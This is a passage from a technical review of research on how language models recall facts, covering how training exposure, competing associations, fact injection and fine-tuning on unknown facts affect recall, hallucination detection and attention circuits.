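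They also trained a classifier on how a model's preference changes when they remove one influential keyword and then test the others. On questions where the model had the relevant knowledge, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91, while three detectors based on internal states scored between 0.57 and 0.73. The classifier also uses some hidden activations, but it performed better with the keyword tests than without them. This suggests detecting such errors may require changing the question to reveal the competition, because the activations from a single run do not show it clearly.

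### Planting a correlation between names and answers

A competing answer can also come from part of a person's name. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created 20,000 fictional people with six attributes each and used 10,000 of them in pretraining, each in 50 text templates. They linked surnames to attribute values, such as a birthplace. With probability ρ, a person's attribute took the value linked to their surname, and otherwise it was random. Raising ρ strengthens the correlation between surname and attribute without changing how often anyone appears.

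The detectors were tested on 2,000 people from the training data and a counterpart for each, made by changing the middle name so that no such person had appeared in training. The model was asked for everyone's birthplace, and the detectors had to separate answers about people in the training data from answers about the counterparts, using output token probabilities, attention patterns or linear probes on the activations.

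Some methods worked well at ρ = 0, but their AUROC fell sharply as ρ approached 0.9. Wang and colleagues plot these results without listing the values. The same decline appeared when they continued pretraining SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, on the invented biographies. As ρ rose, answers about unseen people also matched the surname's assigned value more often, and confident guesses from the surname became hard to distinguish from recall of an individual.

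Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified learning model. When a correlation predicts the label 99% of the time, a model that generalises well also becomes confident about new inputs, so a fixed confidence threshold cannot identify which inputs are new.

But the detector test measures whether a person appeared in training, not whether the model knows a fact about a familiar person. The correlation also reduces how much the model has to remember about each person in the training data. With 200 equally likely birthplaces, ρ = 0.9 reduces this amount from 7.6 bits to about 1.2. Detectors may therefore fail partly because the model has stored weaker memories of people in the training data, and partly because it guesses more confidently about people it hasn't seen.

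The researchers also fine-tuned models to answer "I don't know" about unseen people. Across sizes from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, stronger correlations made the models refuse less often on unseen people and answer less accurately about trained ones. In more detailed tests on one model, nearly all the lost accuracy came from refusing questions about trained people, and the model gave almost no wrong answers. This limits the support for competition, because at ρ = 0.9 about a tenth of the trained people have a birthplace that does not follow their surname, and the model evidently gave the surname's city for few of them.

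Question wording can also create competing associations. When Wang and colleagues often paired one template with questions about a particular attribute, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure based on the answer's probability, fell sharply from nearly 1. A researcher who controls only the names and facts can therefore miss a competing association that the model learned from the wording.

For real questions, the measure was the overlap between Wikipedia articles that mention the entities in the question and those that mention the entities in the model's answer. Greater overlap went with more confident and more consistent answers, and with worse error detection in two open models. One model's answer was that the computer scientist Sarita Adve joined the Association for Computing Machinery in 2020, but the correct organisation was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong organisation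 had an overlap of 0.0785 with "computer scientist", compared with 0.0099 for the right one. This measure does not control for how often each fact appeared in the training data.

### Learning to ignore the subject

In an earlier account, the competing answer is a generic one, such as "actor" for any question about someone's occupation. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan argued in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) that fine-tuning on weakly stored facts teaches a model to give such answers. In their synthetic test, every subject, relation and answer is a single token. Some subjects appear far more often than others during pretraining, while all relations appear equally often. Fine-tuning then replaces the relation token with a new token that represents the question format.

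Fine-tuning on questions about the most frequent subjects led to about 10% higher accuracy on other questions than fine-tuning on questions about the least frequent subjects. The model could complete all the facts as worded in pretraining, so missing knowledge does not explain the gap. The gap grew when subject frequencies were more unequal and shrank with more pretraining.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a one-layer transformer. They define the strength of a stored fact, or its salience, as

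S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s),

where φ(s) and φ(a) are the vectors for the subject and answer, and W is the matrix that converts what the model attends to into scores for possible answers. Salience measures how strongly the subject alone supports the correct answer. When salience is high, fine-tuning increases attention to the subject. When it is low, the question token may predict the answer better, so training moves attention there. All questions about that relation use the same token, so the change also affects other subjects.

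A language model can fail to recall a stored fact when its attention to the fact's subject is at or below d/S, where S is the fact's salience and d is a constant. If d is 1 and attention to the subject is 0.2, facts with a salience of 5 or less are at risk. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that salience grows with the number of times a fact appears, as long as the subject's total appearances are not too large a multiple of that number. In this model, a fact's total exposure matters as well as its balance with other associations.

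They then tested real models on questions about countries, sports and occupations. Both fine-tuning sets contained the same relations and the same three answers, but one used popular subjects and the other obscure ones. On questions with different answers, the model trained on popular subjects scored 44.5% and the other scored 37.4%. In Llama-7B, training on popular subjects also increased attention to the subject. The researchers estimated popularity from Wikipedia, so the experiment did not control how often the facts had appeared in pretraining.

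Later work confirms that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can damage recall of other facts, but suggests a different cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, training on a mixture of known and unknown facts reduced accuracy on other known facts by about 15 percentage points, whereas training only on known facts caused no such decline. With 10,000 invented places, accuracy fell by 10.3 points when the places had city-like names and by 2.1 points when they had random identifiers. With a million places, it fell by 39 points with city-like names and by at most 4 with random identifiers. The models learned all the invented facts in both cases.

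If learning to ignore the subject were the main cause, the random identifiers should have done similar damage. The paper also found that accuracy on other known facts was 93% after training only the attention layers, compared with 78% after training only the MLPs. The attention-only model learned almost none of the new facts. These results weaken the case for an attention shift as the main cause of forgetting, but do not rule it out. Half the training questions concerned facts the model already knew, and Ghosal and colleagues' theory predicts that such questions counteract the shift.

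The later paper instead proposes that learning a new fact also strengthens its answer for other subjects with similar internal representations. Suppose a model learns that the invented city Bergadena is in Greece. The score of "Greece" then rises for Milan too, in proportion to the similarity between the two cities' representations. If it exceeds the score of "Italy", the model has forgotten the correct answer. A wrong answer can therefore gain strength even if no training sentence connects it with the subject, and counting only the statements about Milan would not reveal this effect.

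### What should differ when exposure is equal

Suppose two facts have the same entity exposure and fact exposure, but the model answers only one correctly. If competition explains the difference, the subject representations need not differ in norm or familiarity, and both may contain the correct attribute. The two cases should differ mainly in the margin between the correct answer and its strongest rival at the answer position. The same recall process would produce both answers, with no separate mechanism for errors.

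A model that always picks its highest-scoring answer has by definition ranked another answer above the correct one whenever it is wrong. The view that competing associations cause errors is therefore testable only if an experimenter can use the training data, rather than the error itself, to predict which wrong answer will score highest. The view also does not fit every failure. Jang and colleagues taught only one capital for each new country, yet changing the end of the prompt could still make recall fail.

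Planted correlations could provide a stricter test. An experimenter could include the same small number of biographies for each person, so that recall is imperfect, and study only people whose birthplace contradicts their surname. If competition causes the errors, the model's wrong answers should usually be the city associated with the surname, and these errors should become more common as ρ rises. The model's activations on right and wrong answers should differ mainly in how strongly they favour that city over the true birthplace. If a probe could still separate right from wrong answers matched on this margin, competition between the two cities would not fully explain the errors.

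## The objection that injecting a fact creates new confounds

Injection lets an experimenter count how often a fact appears in training, but the training that adds the fact also changes the rest of the model. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a finished model on 1,000 invented birthplaces, then compares its activations on these with its activations on real birthplaces it can't recall. The model was trained on the invented birthplaces recently and in only a few sentence patterns, and this training also changed the weights used for every birthplace question. Either the training conditions or the weight changes could cause a difference in activations, even if the researcher's counts are accurate. The invented text may also help the model answer without recalling the fact, through cues in its style or by making certain answers more likely across all prompts.

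The objection has most force against fine-tuning and continued pretraining, because both alter a model that can already recall facts.

### New facts disturb the recall of old ones

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, measured this side effect on invented facts. Their Biography-Reasoning dataset has 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 people, then fine-tuned the model on questions about 1,000 of these people and kept the other 1,000 for testing. The remaining 1,000 people in the dataset did not appear in the biographies, so facts about them served as the unknown facts.

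This arrangement let them set the share of unknown facts separately for each attribute. In the baseline, every fine-tuning question was about someone in the biographies. In each variant, they replaced all the questions on one attribute with questions about the unseen people and kept the questions on the other three attributes unchanged. The table gives accuracy on the test people for the attribute whose questions were replaced, and on real questions that the model could answer before the experiment.

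| Replaced attribute | Accuracy on it, baseline | Accuracy on it, variant | Accuracy on real questions (baseline 19.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Degree subject | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Exposure to the tested facts was identical in every version, yet recall fell by more than half on the replaced attribute and by an average of only 1.5 percentage points on the other three. A rerun with real entities showed the same pattern, with a drop of 36.9% on the affected relation and 3.3% on the others.

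Dang and colleagues also varied the share of unknown facts within one attribute. When they kept the remaining known facts in the training set, accuracy declined slowly until most of the facts were unknown, but when they removed the known facts, even a few unknown ones reduced accuracy severely. Part of this contrast may simply be due to the smaller number of training questions. If unknown facts replace 5% of the questions about an attribute and the researchers delete the rest, the model trains on only a twentieth as many questions about that attribute.

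Injecting only invented birthplaces may impair the model's recall of real ones. Some real facts in the "unknown" group could then be facts the model knew before the injection, so it is safer to test each fact both before and after.

The damage also depends on wording. In the reasoning questions that give the dataset its name, accuracy fell by 25.6% on the question type that used unknown facts. It fell by 18.8% on versions with the same meaning and nearly the same words, by 16.6% on versions with similar words but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on versions with the same meaning but different words. Accuracy will fall more on real prompts that resemble the injection sentences than on others.

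The number of parameter updates matters too. When Dang and colleagues taught unknown birth years through continued pretraining, accuracy on known birth years was 56.0%, compared with 65.5% without the unknown facts. With smaller batches, which meant many more updates, the figures were 1.9% and 41.9%. This can confound experiments that train a separate model at each dose, since a model trained on a fact 64 times may also have gone through more updates. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all the doses within one run.

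### Less attention to names, or interference?

Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to a loss of attention to names. They measured the model's attention to the name's tokens while it produced the answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. Attention and accuracy both fell as the share of unknown facts rose, much as Ghosal and colleagues' theory would predict.

To test for cause and effect, they added a penalty for changes in the attention layers' outputs. With the penalty, the model made far fewer errors on the replaced attribute and on the real questions. But on the real questions, attention to names fell further than it had without the penalty, so the amount of attention on the name can't explain the errors by itself. The drop in errors suggests that changes in the attention layers' outputs contribute to them.

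Their remedy is to end the training with known facts. In the hardest case, the last 5%, 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning questions were about known people, and all the earlier ones were about unseen people. The control used the same questions in shuffled order. Even at 5%, putting the known facts last worked much better than shuffling, and at 20% accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Attention to names also rose. The improvement extended to attributes that the final questions did not cover, so it involves more than rehearsing particular facts.

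As a control for recall experiments, though, this repair may favour real known facts over injected ones, because it ends by training the model to answer from older memories.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* compares three other explanations. If fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, all unknown facts should do similar harm. If the model runs out of capacity, the harm should grow with the number of new facts, whatever their names. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, the harm should depend on how closely the new names resemble the old. The large gap between city-like names and random identifiers favours interference. In a finer test, the researchers taught 10,000 invented places under four kinds of name, made by replacing more and more of a city-like name with random tokens, and the results also supported interference.

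| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Loss of accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

Similarity here is the average cosine similarity between last-layer activations. The loss rises with similarity at each step, although the number of facts and the training were the same each time. This is the best evidence so far on why late injection damages older facts. It also fits the wording effect that Dang and colleagues found, since in both studies new facts do the most harm to whatever resembles them.

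The paper also gives a formula for the chance that a model forgets a fact. It depends on

m / (η √(S/d)),

where m is the margin by which the right answer leads before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate and d is the size of the vectors. S is the number of new facts times their average squared similarity to the old one. The smaller this ratio, the likelier the model is to forget the fact. The formula can't predict the amount of damage from the similarities in the table. It would give a million random identifiers an S of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, compared with roughly 5,000 for 10,000 city-like names. Yet the million identifiers cost at most four points. The researchers themselves treat the account as qualitative.

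Using random identifiers as names in injected facts leaves the model's other facts almost intact, but a probe could easily distinguish the identifiers from real names. Realistic names make the comparison fairer but damage the other facts the most.

### Protecting the old facts

The same paper tests a remedy called self-distillation. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on known facts and froze a copy. They then trained the model on new facts, penalising it when its output probabilities departed from the copy's. The loss of accuracy on other known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. Penalising changes in the weights was much less effective.

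Activations change even with self-distillation. The researchers measured how much the activation at the last token of a real place's name changed direction during training, as 1 minus the cosine similarity. This change reached about 0.11 after ordinary fine-tuning on city-like names, but levelled off at about 0.05 with self-distillation or with random identifiers. They attribute the remaining change to learning the question format. A comparison of activations before and after injection would include this change even when injection does little harm to old facts.

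Replay, which mixes old material into the new training, gives only partial protection. The 15-point drop occurred even though half the training questions concerned known facts. In *FictionalQA*, ordinary web text made up 95% of each batch on average. Loss on other web text showed no serious harm, but loss on the answers to real trivia questions still rose. It rose about as much when the researchers left out the fiction, so ordinary text may fail to protect facts it doesn't mention.

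Pretraining from scratch avoids late changes to a finished model, as long as the experimenter tests recall with sentence completions, as Zucchet and colleagues did, and adds no fine-tuning on questions. Besides its cost and limited realism, this method leaves no earlier version of the finished model to compare with. Experimenters can compare the model's accuracy with that of a second model trained without the injected facts, but they generally can't subtract one model's activations from the other's.

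### A shift common to all the old facts

Recall can also fail temporarily during injection. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* trained an eight-layer model on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. It split the possible answers for each attribute in half, gave one half to each group, and then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of group A collapsed, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly eroded. Fine-tuning included no facts about group A, so the model must have kept many of them through the collapse. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of group A declined slowly from the start.

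To find what had hidden the facts, the researchers looked at the scores that the model gives to possible answers before it converts them into probabilities. For an old fact a, they divided the change in these scores since the start of fine-tuning into two parts:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t).

Here c(t) is the average change over all of group A's facts about the same attribute, and v_a(t) is the rest of the change for the individual fact. Subtracting c(t) removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Adding c(t) alone to the original scores produced a shallower collapse and a recovery. The common shift c(t) had raised the scores of answers from group B's half above those of answers from group A's half.

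A simplified model explains why the common part changes first. Questions about the same attribute share most of their wording, so their internal representations share a component. In this model, with 128 new facts, the shared part of their errors changes every representation with a weight of 0.5, while the error on a single fact changes its own representation with a weight of 1/128. The model therefore learns which group of answers to favour long before it learns which answer goes with which person.

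The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each vector to a fixed length. While the shift is large, it makes up most of that length, so the components that distinguish one fact from another are small. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and further training reduces it.

In the eight-layer model, which has no MLPs, the shift came mostly from the weights that determine what attention passes on, with little contribution from those that determine where attention goes. This may help explain how Dang and colleagues reduced errors on real questions while attention to names kept falling.

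Injection can shift a detector's scores on injected and uninjected facts alike, which seriously confounds a comparison of the same facts before and after injection. Suppose the detector's average score rises from 1.0 to 3.0 on the injected facts and from 1.0 to 2.4 on similar facts the experimenter did not inject. Then 1.4 of the 2.0 points come from a change that affects both groups, and only 0.6 are specific to the injected facts. Without the second group, the experimenter would attribute the whole rise to learning the fact.

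This subtraction works best for linear measures. If every activation moves by the same vector, a linear probe's scores all change by the same amount. The probe still ranks the facts in the same order, so its AUROC within one model stays the same, though a cut-off chosen before the injection may misclassify many facts. Subtraction works less well for the norm, because the effect of a shift on a vector's length depends on the vector's direction.

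The timing of the measurement also matters, because an experimenter who sorted facts into known and unknown at the low point of the collapse would call many stored facts unknown. When the researchers varied the learning rate and batch size, the number of training steps needed to reach the low point changed by a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts at that point stayed nearly the same. Measuring at several levels of accuracy on the new facts is therefore more informative than measuring after a fixed number of steps.

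They repeated the test in OLMo 2 1B, a model with ordinary pretraining, using 422 real facts that it could already recall. Injecting facts about invented people again caused a collapse in recall followed by a recovery. The researchers then removed the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix, which brought back most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size did not have this effect. However, the edit also lowers recall of the new facts, so a researcher can't use it to clean up a model and then study the injected facts as if the edit had not affected them.

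### Better answers without the fact

The second half of the objection concerns the invented text. For *FictionalQA*, GPT-4o wrote documents on 100 fictional events in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the documents for two-thirds of the events, then asked it four-choice questions about all 100.

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
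|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

Only half a point of the gain depended on whether the model had trained on documents about the event. Training on web text alone produced no similar gain, so the fictional documents caused the improvement, but mostly not by teaching the model the facts being tested.

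Some of the gain on left-out events came from poor answer options. The phrase "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in almost a third of the questions, regardless of topic. In 29.5% of the left-out questions that the model learned to answer, this phrase had been its first choice before training. The model could improve on these simply by no longer preferring an implausible phrase. The documents may also share names or ideas across events, because one model wrote them all, so the gain may not come only from style.

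One tested and easy remedy is to leave some events out of training and subtract the gain on them from the gain on the injected events. This also removes any gain from content the two sets share. Leaving out a style of document is a different control. Training without any news articles, or without any blog posts, improved performance on the questions about as much as training on all five styles. Success after such training can't come from copying a sentence in the missing style, but it can still come from a general sense of what answers in this fictional world look like.

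An injected answer can also spread to questions that have nothing to do with the fact. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion" in a passage that links the colour with joy. After training on that passage, a model also began to describe human skin, sand and polluted water as vermilion. Their measure of this leakage is the average, over unrelated test sentences, of

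P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training).

The leakage was strongest in sentences on the same theme, here colours, and much weaker elsewhere. It was also predictable, because keywords leaked when the model had given them a probability below about one in a thousand in the training passage, while more probable ones hardly leaked. When Sun and colleagues showed the model a passage only once every 20 steps, this pattern appeared after the model had seen it three times.

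Experimenters choose invented facts whose answers a model can't guess, but such surprising answers make leakage more likely. If a model gives "Trieste" a higher probability after "Edda Varnholt was born in", the city may have become more likely after every name. An experimenter could check by measuring the rise in log probability for Varnholt and subtracting the average rise for people never linked to Trieste. This would remove leakage that affects all names equally, but not leakage that is stronger for names like hers.

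Sun and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the leakage. One rewrites the passage with intermediate steps so that the keyword is less surprising. On the 48 passages that leaked most, this cut measured leakage by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama models. The other discards the largest 8% of the parameter updates. This cut leakage by a median of 96% in PaLM-2 and left memory of the passage largely intact.

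Both methods have drawbacks for a study of recall. Rewriting the text changes its wording and may change how often it mentions the subject or the answer. Discarding the largest updates produces a model that has learned in an unusual way, and Sun and colleagues do not know why this method works.

### Sham facts and unfamiliar real names

A sham injection would use the same names, sentences and answers as a real one without giving the model a fact to learn. Varnholt's birthplace has to change each time she is mentioned. If the answers were shuffled only once, every sentence about her would give the same birthplace, taken from another invented person, and the model would learn that as a fact.

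The most useful version would include both kinds of people in the same run, half with a fixed birthplace and half with a changing one, using equal numbers of mentions and the same cities. Familiarity with the names, practice with the sentences, the common shift and the general leakage of answers should then be similar for both halves. This matters because training on Jang and colleagues' wrong country-capital pairs still improved the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts about other capitals. But they used the false pairs as practice before the injection, and no study in this section ran a sham version of the injected facts themselves.

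The sham also has a weakness, because the model can't beat the no-knowledge baseline on the changing birthplaces. These sentences keep producing large errors after the model has learned the fixed ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, the common shift receded only once the model had learned the new facts, so it might never recede in a separate sham model. Training one model on both groups avoids that mismatch, but the model may still learn that certain people's birthplaces are unpredictable. A probe could detect this learned uncertainty and appear to detect a missing fact.

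Using real names the model doesn't know addresses the worry that invented names are odd, or that models claim to recognise them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, researchers taught OLMo who makes real products whose makers it had been unable to name. Its recall of old facts declined, as it had when they taught it about invented people, but this time it never recovered. The researchers suggest that a product's type hints at its maker, so a shift shared by all the new facts remains useful even after the model has learned them.

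Results from invented names may therefore not carry over to real ones, but this comparison can't settle it because the two sets of facts differed in other ways. The invented people had four attributes and answers from pools of 66 real entities, while the products had one attribute and 407 possible makers. The researchers chose products whose makers the model didn't know, but they didn't control how often the product names had appeared in pretraining. An experimenter could count those mentions in OLMo's public training data, choose products with very few, and assign their makers at random. This would pair real names with arbitrary answers, but any true statement of a product's maker in the pretraining data would compete with the injected one.

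## Whether the recall machinery changes with the number of exposures

A model may recall a fact it saw 200 times differently from one it saw twice. It could use different components for the two facts, or the same components with a weaker memory of the rare fact. If the machinery is the same, a detector that uses internal signs of knowledge and was developed on frequent facts has a reasonable chance of working on rare ones. If the machinery changes, researchers would have to repeat the comparison of known and unknown facts at each level of exposure.

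Studies of natural text don't settle whether the recall machinery changes with the number of exposures. Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map is likely to approximate a relation well once the relation's subjects and objects appear together often enough on average, so the form of recall may change as exposure grows. But the threshold applies to the average over a whole relation, so a rare fact could still use a linear map that the relation's frequent facts helped to create.

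Calderon and colleagues argue that large models have encoded most rare facts and mainly have trouble recalling them, which challenges the idea that the memories are weak. However, they test encoding by giving the model about 100 words of the original text, which might be enough to recover a weak memory. Experiments with invented people can examine the recall machinery more directly.

### Lending a new model trained attention patterns

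Zucchet and colleagues trained their standard model, which has eight layers and 44 million parameters, for 16,000 steps on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each step used 128 biographies, so each person appeared in an average of 32 biographies over the whole run.

The model's loss fell quickly to the no-knowledge baseline, plateaued there, and fell again as the model learned about individuals. The same three phases appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and even when a recurrent network, which passes information along the text token by token, replaced attention.

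Doubling the number of people roughly doubled the length of the plateau. It also halved how often each person appeared, so the plateau must have ended after roughly the same number of biographies per person. This fits a statistical explanation, in which the model has to train on several biographies of someone before it can learn that the values belong to that person.

Zucchet and colleagues also propose a mechanical explanation. Training corrects a model by sending its prediction errors back through the network. The model would store a person's birthplace at the name, but an error about the birthplace produces little useful correction there if the answer position does not yet attend to the name. The model therefore first has to link the name to the answer by forming a circuit, which is a set of connected components that carries out a task.

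They tested this with a method they call attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it at various steps. They then trained a new model from the same initial random weights. At every layer, they replaced the new model's attention pattern, which specifies how much each token draws on each earlier token, with the one a saved copy produced on the same text. The new model still had to learn all the facts itself.

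The new model learned better when its attention patterns came from a copy of the reference model saved later in the plateau. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model was predicting from the type of attribute alone, and it attended to the words indicating the type at the expense of the name. Attention from the answer position to the name then rose throughout the plateau.

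This suggests a shared circuit, because attending to the name is useful whoever the person is, and only the information stored about each name has to differ. But the reference model and the new model were trained on the same people, so the patching experiment alone does not show that the patterns would help with anyone else.

Another experiment gives better evidence of sharing. Zucchet and colleagues divided the population into groups and trained a single model on each group in turn. New groups became easier to learn as training went on, until the falling learning rate slowed all learning. The attention patterns also improved over this period, and the researchers think this is probably why new groups became easier to learn. Circuits formed on earlier groups apparently helped the model learn about people it had never seen.

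### Frequent people help the model learn about rare ones

If people share a recall circuit, the model should be able to form it on a few frequent people and then use it for the rest. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making some people more common than others. They gave the person ranked i a probability of appearing proportional to

i^(−α).

Everyone is equally common when α is 0, but at 0.7 the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth most common. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. Higher values lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the few most common people. After the plateau, uneven frequencies slowed learning because rare people appeared too seldom.

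A warm-up schedule avoids this trade-off by training on a subset of people first and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, the model trained this way got 94.92% of attributes right. Zucchet and colleagues checked whether learning about fewer people would have worked as well. A model trained on 83,000 people got 97.72% of their attributes right, but that equals 63.26% across all 128,000. The warm-up model must therefore have learned much about people outside any subset of 83,000.

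Using a simpler task, Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen later found in *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) that repetition can greatly speed up how quickly a model learns to focus attention on a few relevant tokens. People who appear often in the training data may help for the same reason, since they supply the repetition that forms the circuit.

These experiments show that exposure to some people makes others easier to learn. They do not compare the components the finished model uses for people it saw rarely and people it saw often, so the model could still develop extra machinery for people it sees very often.

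### People the model has never seen

The model also behaves as if it applies the same process to names it has never seen. Soon after the plateau, it began to recall the people in its training data and to give confident wrong answers about people left out of training, although it was less confident about the people left out. A shared circuit that looks up every name would probably produce this pattern if unfamiliar names partly matched the stored ones. But different internal processes could produce the same level of confidence in the output.

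Adding new people after training was much more disruptive than adding exposures to existing ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its recall of the original population collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. The collapse was worse when more people were added. Mixing old biographies into the training data reduced the lasting damage but did not prevent the initial decline.

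They also fine-tuned a model on rare people who were already in its training data. This population had 8,000 frequent people and 120,000 rare people who appeared one-eighth as often, in about 11 biographies each. The model knew about half of the rare people's attributes before fine-tuning and nearly 70% afterwards, without a rapid collapse. Even modest earlier exposure therefore changed how the model responded to further training.

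Zucchet and colleagues measured attention patterns while fine-tuning the model on 4,000 new people, to find out what the fine-tuning had disrupted. The patterns barely changed. The researchers then trained a network with one hidden layer and no attention to associate 8,192 random vectors with 30 possible answers. Training this network on new associations reproduced the main features of the collapse. They concluded that fine-tuning mainly corrupts memories in the MLPs and leaves the attention part of the recall circuit largely intact.

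The small network shows that MLPs can produce the collapse without attention, but not that they are the only possible cause. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, recall also collapsed in a model with attention layers but no MLPs.

### Does attention to the name fall?

Dang and colleagues found that attention to names declined as they fine-tuned on a larger share of unknown facts. This seems to contradict Zucchet and colleagues, who reported stable attention, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

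| | Zucchet and colleagues | Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 44 million parameters, 8 layers | 1.5 billion parameters, 28 layers |
| Earlier training | Invented biographies only | Ordinary pretraining, then invented biographies |
| Fine-tuning text | More biographies in a familiar format | Questions and answers |
| Attention from the answer position | To the last token of the name | To the name's tokens, averaged over layers 12 to 24 |
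| Point of comparison | The same model before fine-tuning | Another model fine-tuned only on known facts |

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. Suppose attention to the name starts at 0.20, rises to 0.26 after fine-tuning on known facts, and stays at 0.20 after fine-tuning on unknown facts. Attention after training on unknown facts is then unchanged from the starting point but 23% lower than in the model trained on known facts.

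Dang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on known facts increases attention to names. They fine-tuned a model only on known facts and penalized changes to the outputs of its attention layers. It ended with 9.21% less attention to names and 3.67% lower accuracy than a model trained on known facts without the penalty. Some of the apparent fall in attention after training on unknown facts could therefore be the absence of this increase. Measuring attention before fine-tuning as well would show how much.

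The format of the training text could also matter. A model trained on thousands of biographies can already locate the name in a new one. A model that starts to answer questions has to learn where to attend in a new kind of text, so its attention is more likely to change. The difference in earlier training could have a similar effect, because a small model trained only on biographies doesn't need its attention layers for anything else.

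*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* gives some evidence that the damage comes from the MLPs. Updating only the MLPs, with the attention weights unchanged, taught the model almost as many new facts as updating every layer, and did almost as much damage to other facts it already knew.

The attention patterns could still have changed, because attention layers compute them from activations that depend on the MLPs below. Changing only the MLPs could therefore make the model attend less to names. To resolve the conflict, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on known and unknown people, in both formats, and measure attention to the name before and after each run.

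### Finding a circuit for each frequency band

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, looked directly for the components involved in recalling rare and frequent facts. They continued pretraining four models, with 124 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on biographies of 50,000 people. Each biography gives a birth date, a city, a degree subject, a university and a company. Each person had between 1 and 27 biographies, and the researchers grouped people by whether they had one, two to five, or more than five.

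Even people in the lowest band appeared repeatedly during training, because the models went through the corpus several times. GPT-2 Small made 25 passes, so someone with one biography appeared 25 times and someone with 27 biographies appeared 675 times. People with more biographies also had more varied text, because each biography used randomly chosen sentence templates in random order.

To find a circuit, Ou and colleagues treated the model as a network in which attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) and MLPs are linked by connections. They ran it on a prompt such as "s lives in the city of", where s is a person's name, and on the same prompt with another name of equal token length. They scored the connection e from component u to component v by

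S(e) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂aᵥ, for k = 1 to m.

Here aᵤ and a′ᵤ are the outputs of u for the original name and the substitute, x and x′ are the input vectors of the two prompts, and aᵥ is the activation at v. L is the loss, which falls when the model favours the first person's answer over the second's. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the connection carried the substitute's signal. The researchers averaged the derivative over m = 5 points between the two prompts to make the estimate more reliable.

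They kept the highest-scoring connections, enough to retain over 70% of the full model's performance. For GPT-2 Small, they kept 8,000 of 32,491 connections. They then tested whether this circuit alone ranked the first token of the correct answer among its ten most likely predictions. This test is lenient because a model that knew nothing about the person could pass 10% of the time if the attribute had 100 equally likely values with different first tokens.

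Circuits performed better on people who appeared more often, and better on new facts about existing entities than on facts about wholly new ones. For the existing entities, the researchers gave invented attributes to celebrity names from Wikipedia. The models learned these facts faster than facts about new entities, even though the celebrities' real cities and employers might have competed with the invented ones. Earlier exposure to the names may have helped, but the names could also differ in other ways, such as token count, so the comparison does not isolate familiarity.

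### How the circuits developed

Ou and colleagues found that the circuits changed in two stages. They scaled the absolute scores of each circuit's connections to add up to 1 and calculated the entropy, which is lower when fewer connections account for most of the importance. The entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown began at the seventh pass through the data for GPT-2 Small, the fourth for GPT-2 Medium and the first for the other two models.

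Before the turning point in the GPT-2 models, attention heads that read mainly from the subject became more common in the middle and upper layers. Afterwards, their share of the circuit stabilised while performance continued to improve. The researchers infer that the models first developed extraction and then enriched the subject representations in the lower layers. Zucchet and colleagues similarly found that the attention circuit formed before most of the facts were learned.

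The researchers also took the connections found at one point in GPT-2 Small's training and tested them at other points. Connections from after the turning point eventually performed 54% better on average than those from before it, so both the arrangement of the circuit and the information stored in its components matter. However, these models could already recall real facts before the experiment, so some of the early change may reflect adaptation to the biographies' wording.

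### Moving circuits between bands

In an appendix, Ou and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on people in one frequency band would work for people in another. If rare facts depended on separate machinery, a circuit found on people seen rarely in training should do better than one found on people seen often when both are tested on rarely seen people, and worse when both are tested on frequently seen people.

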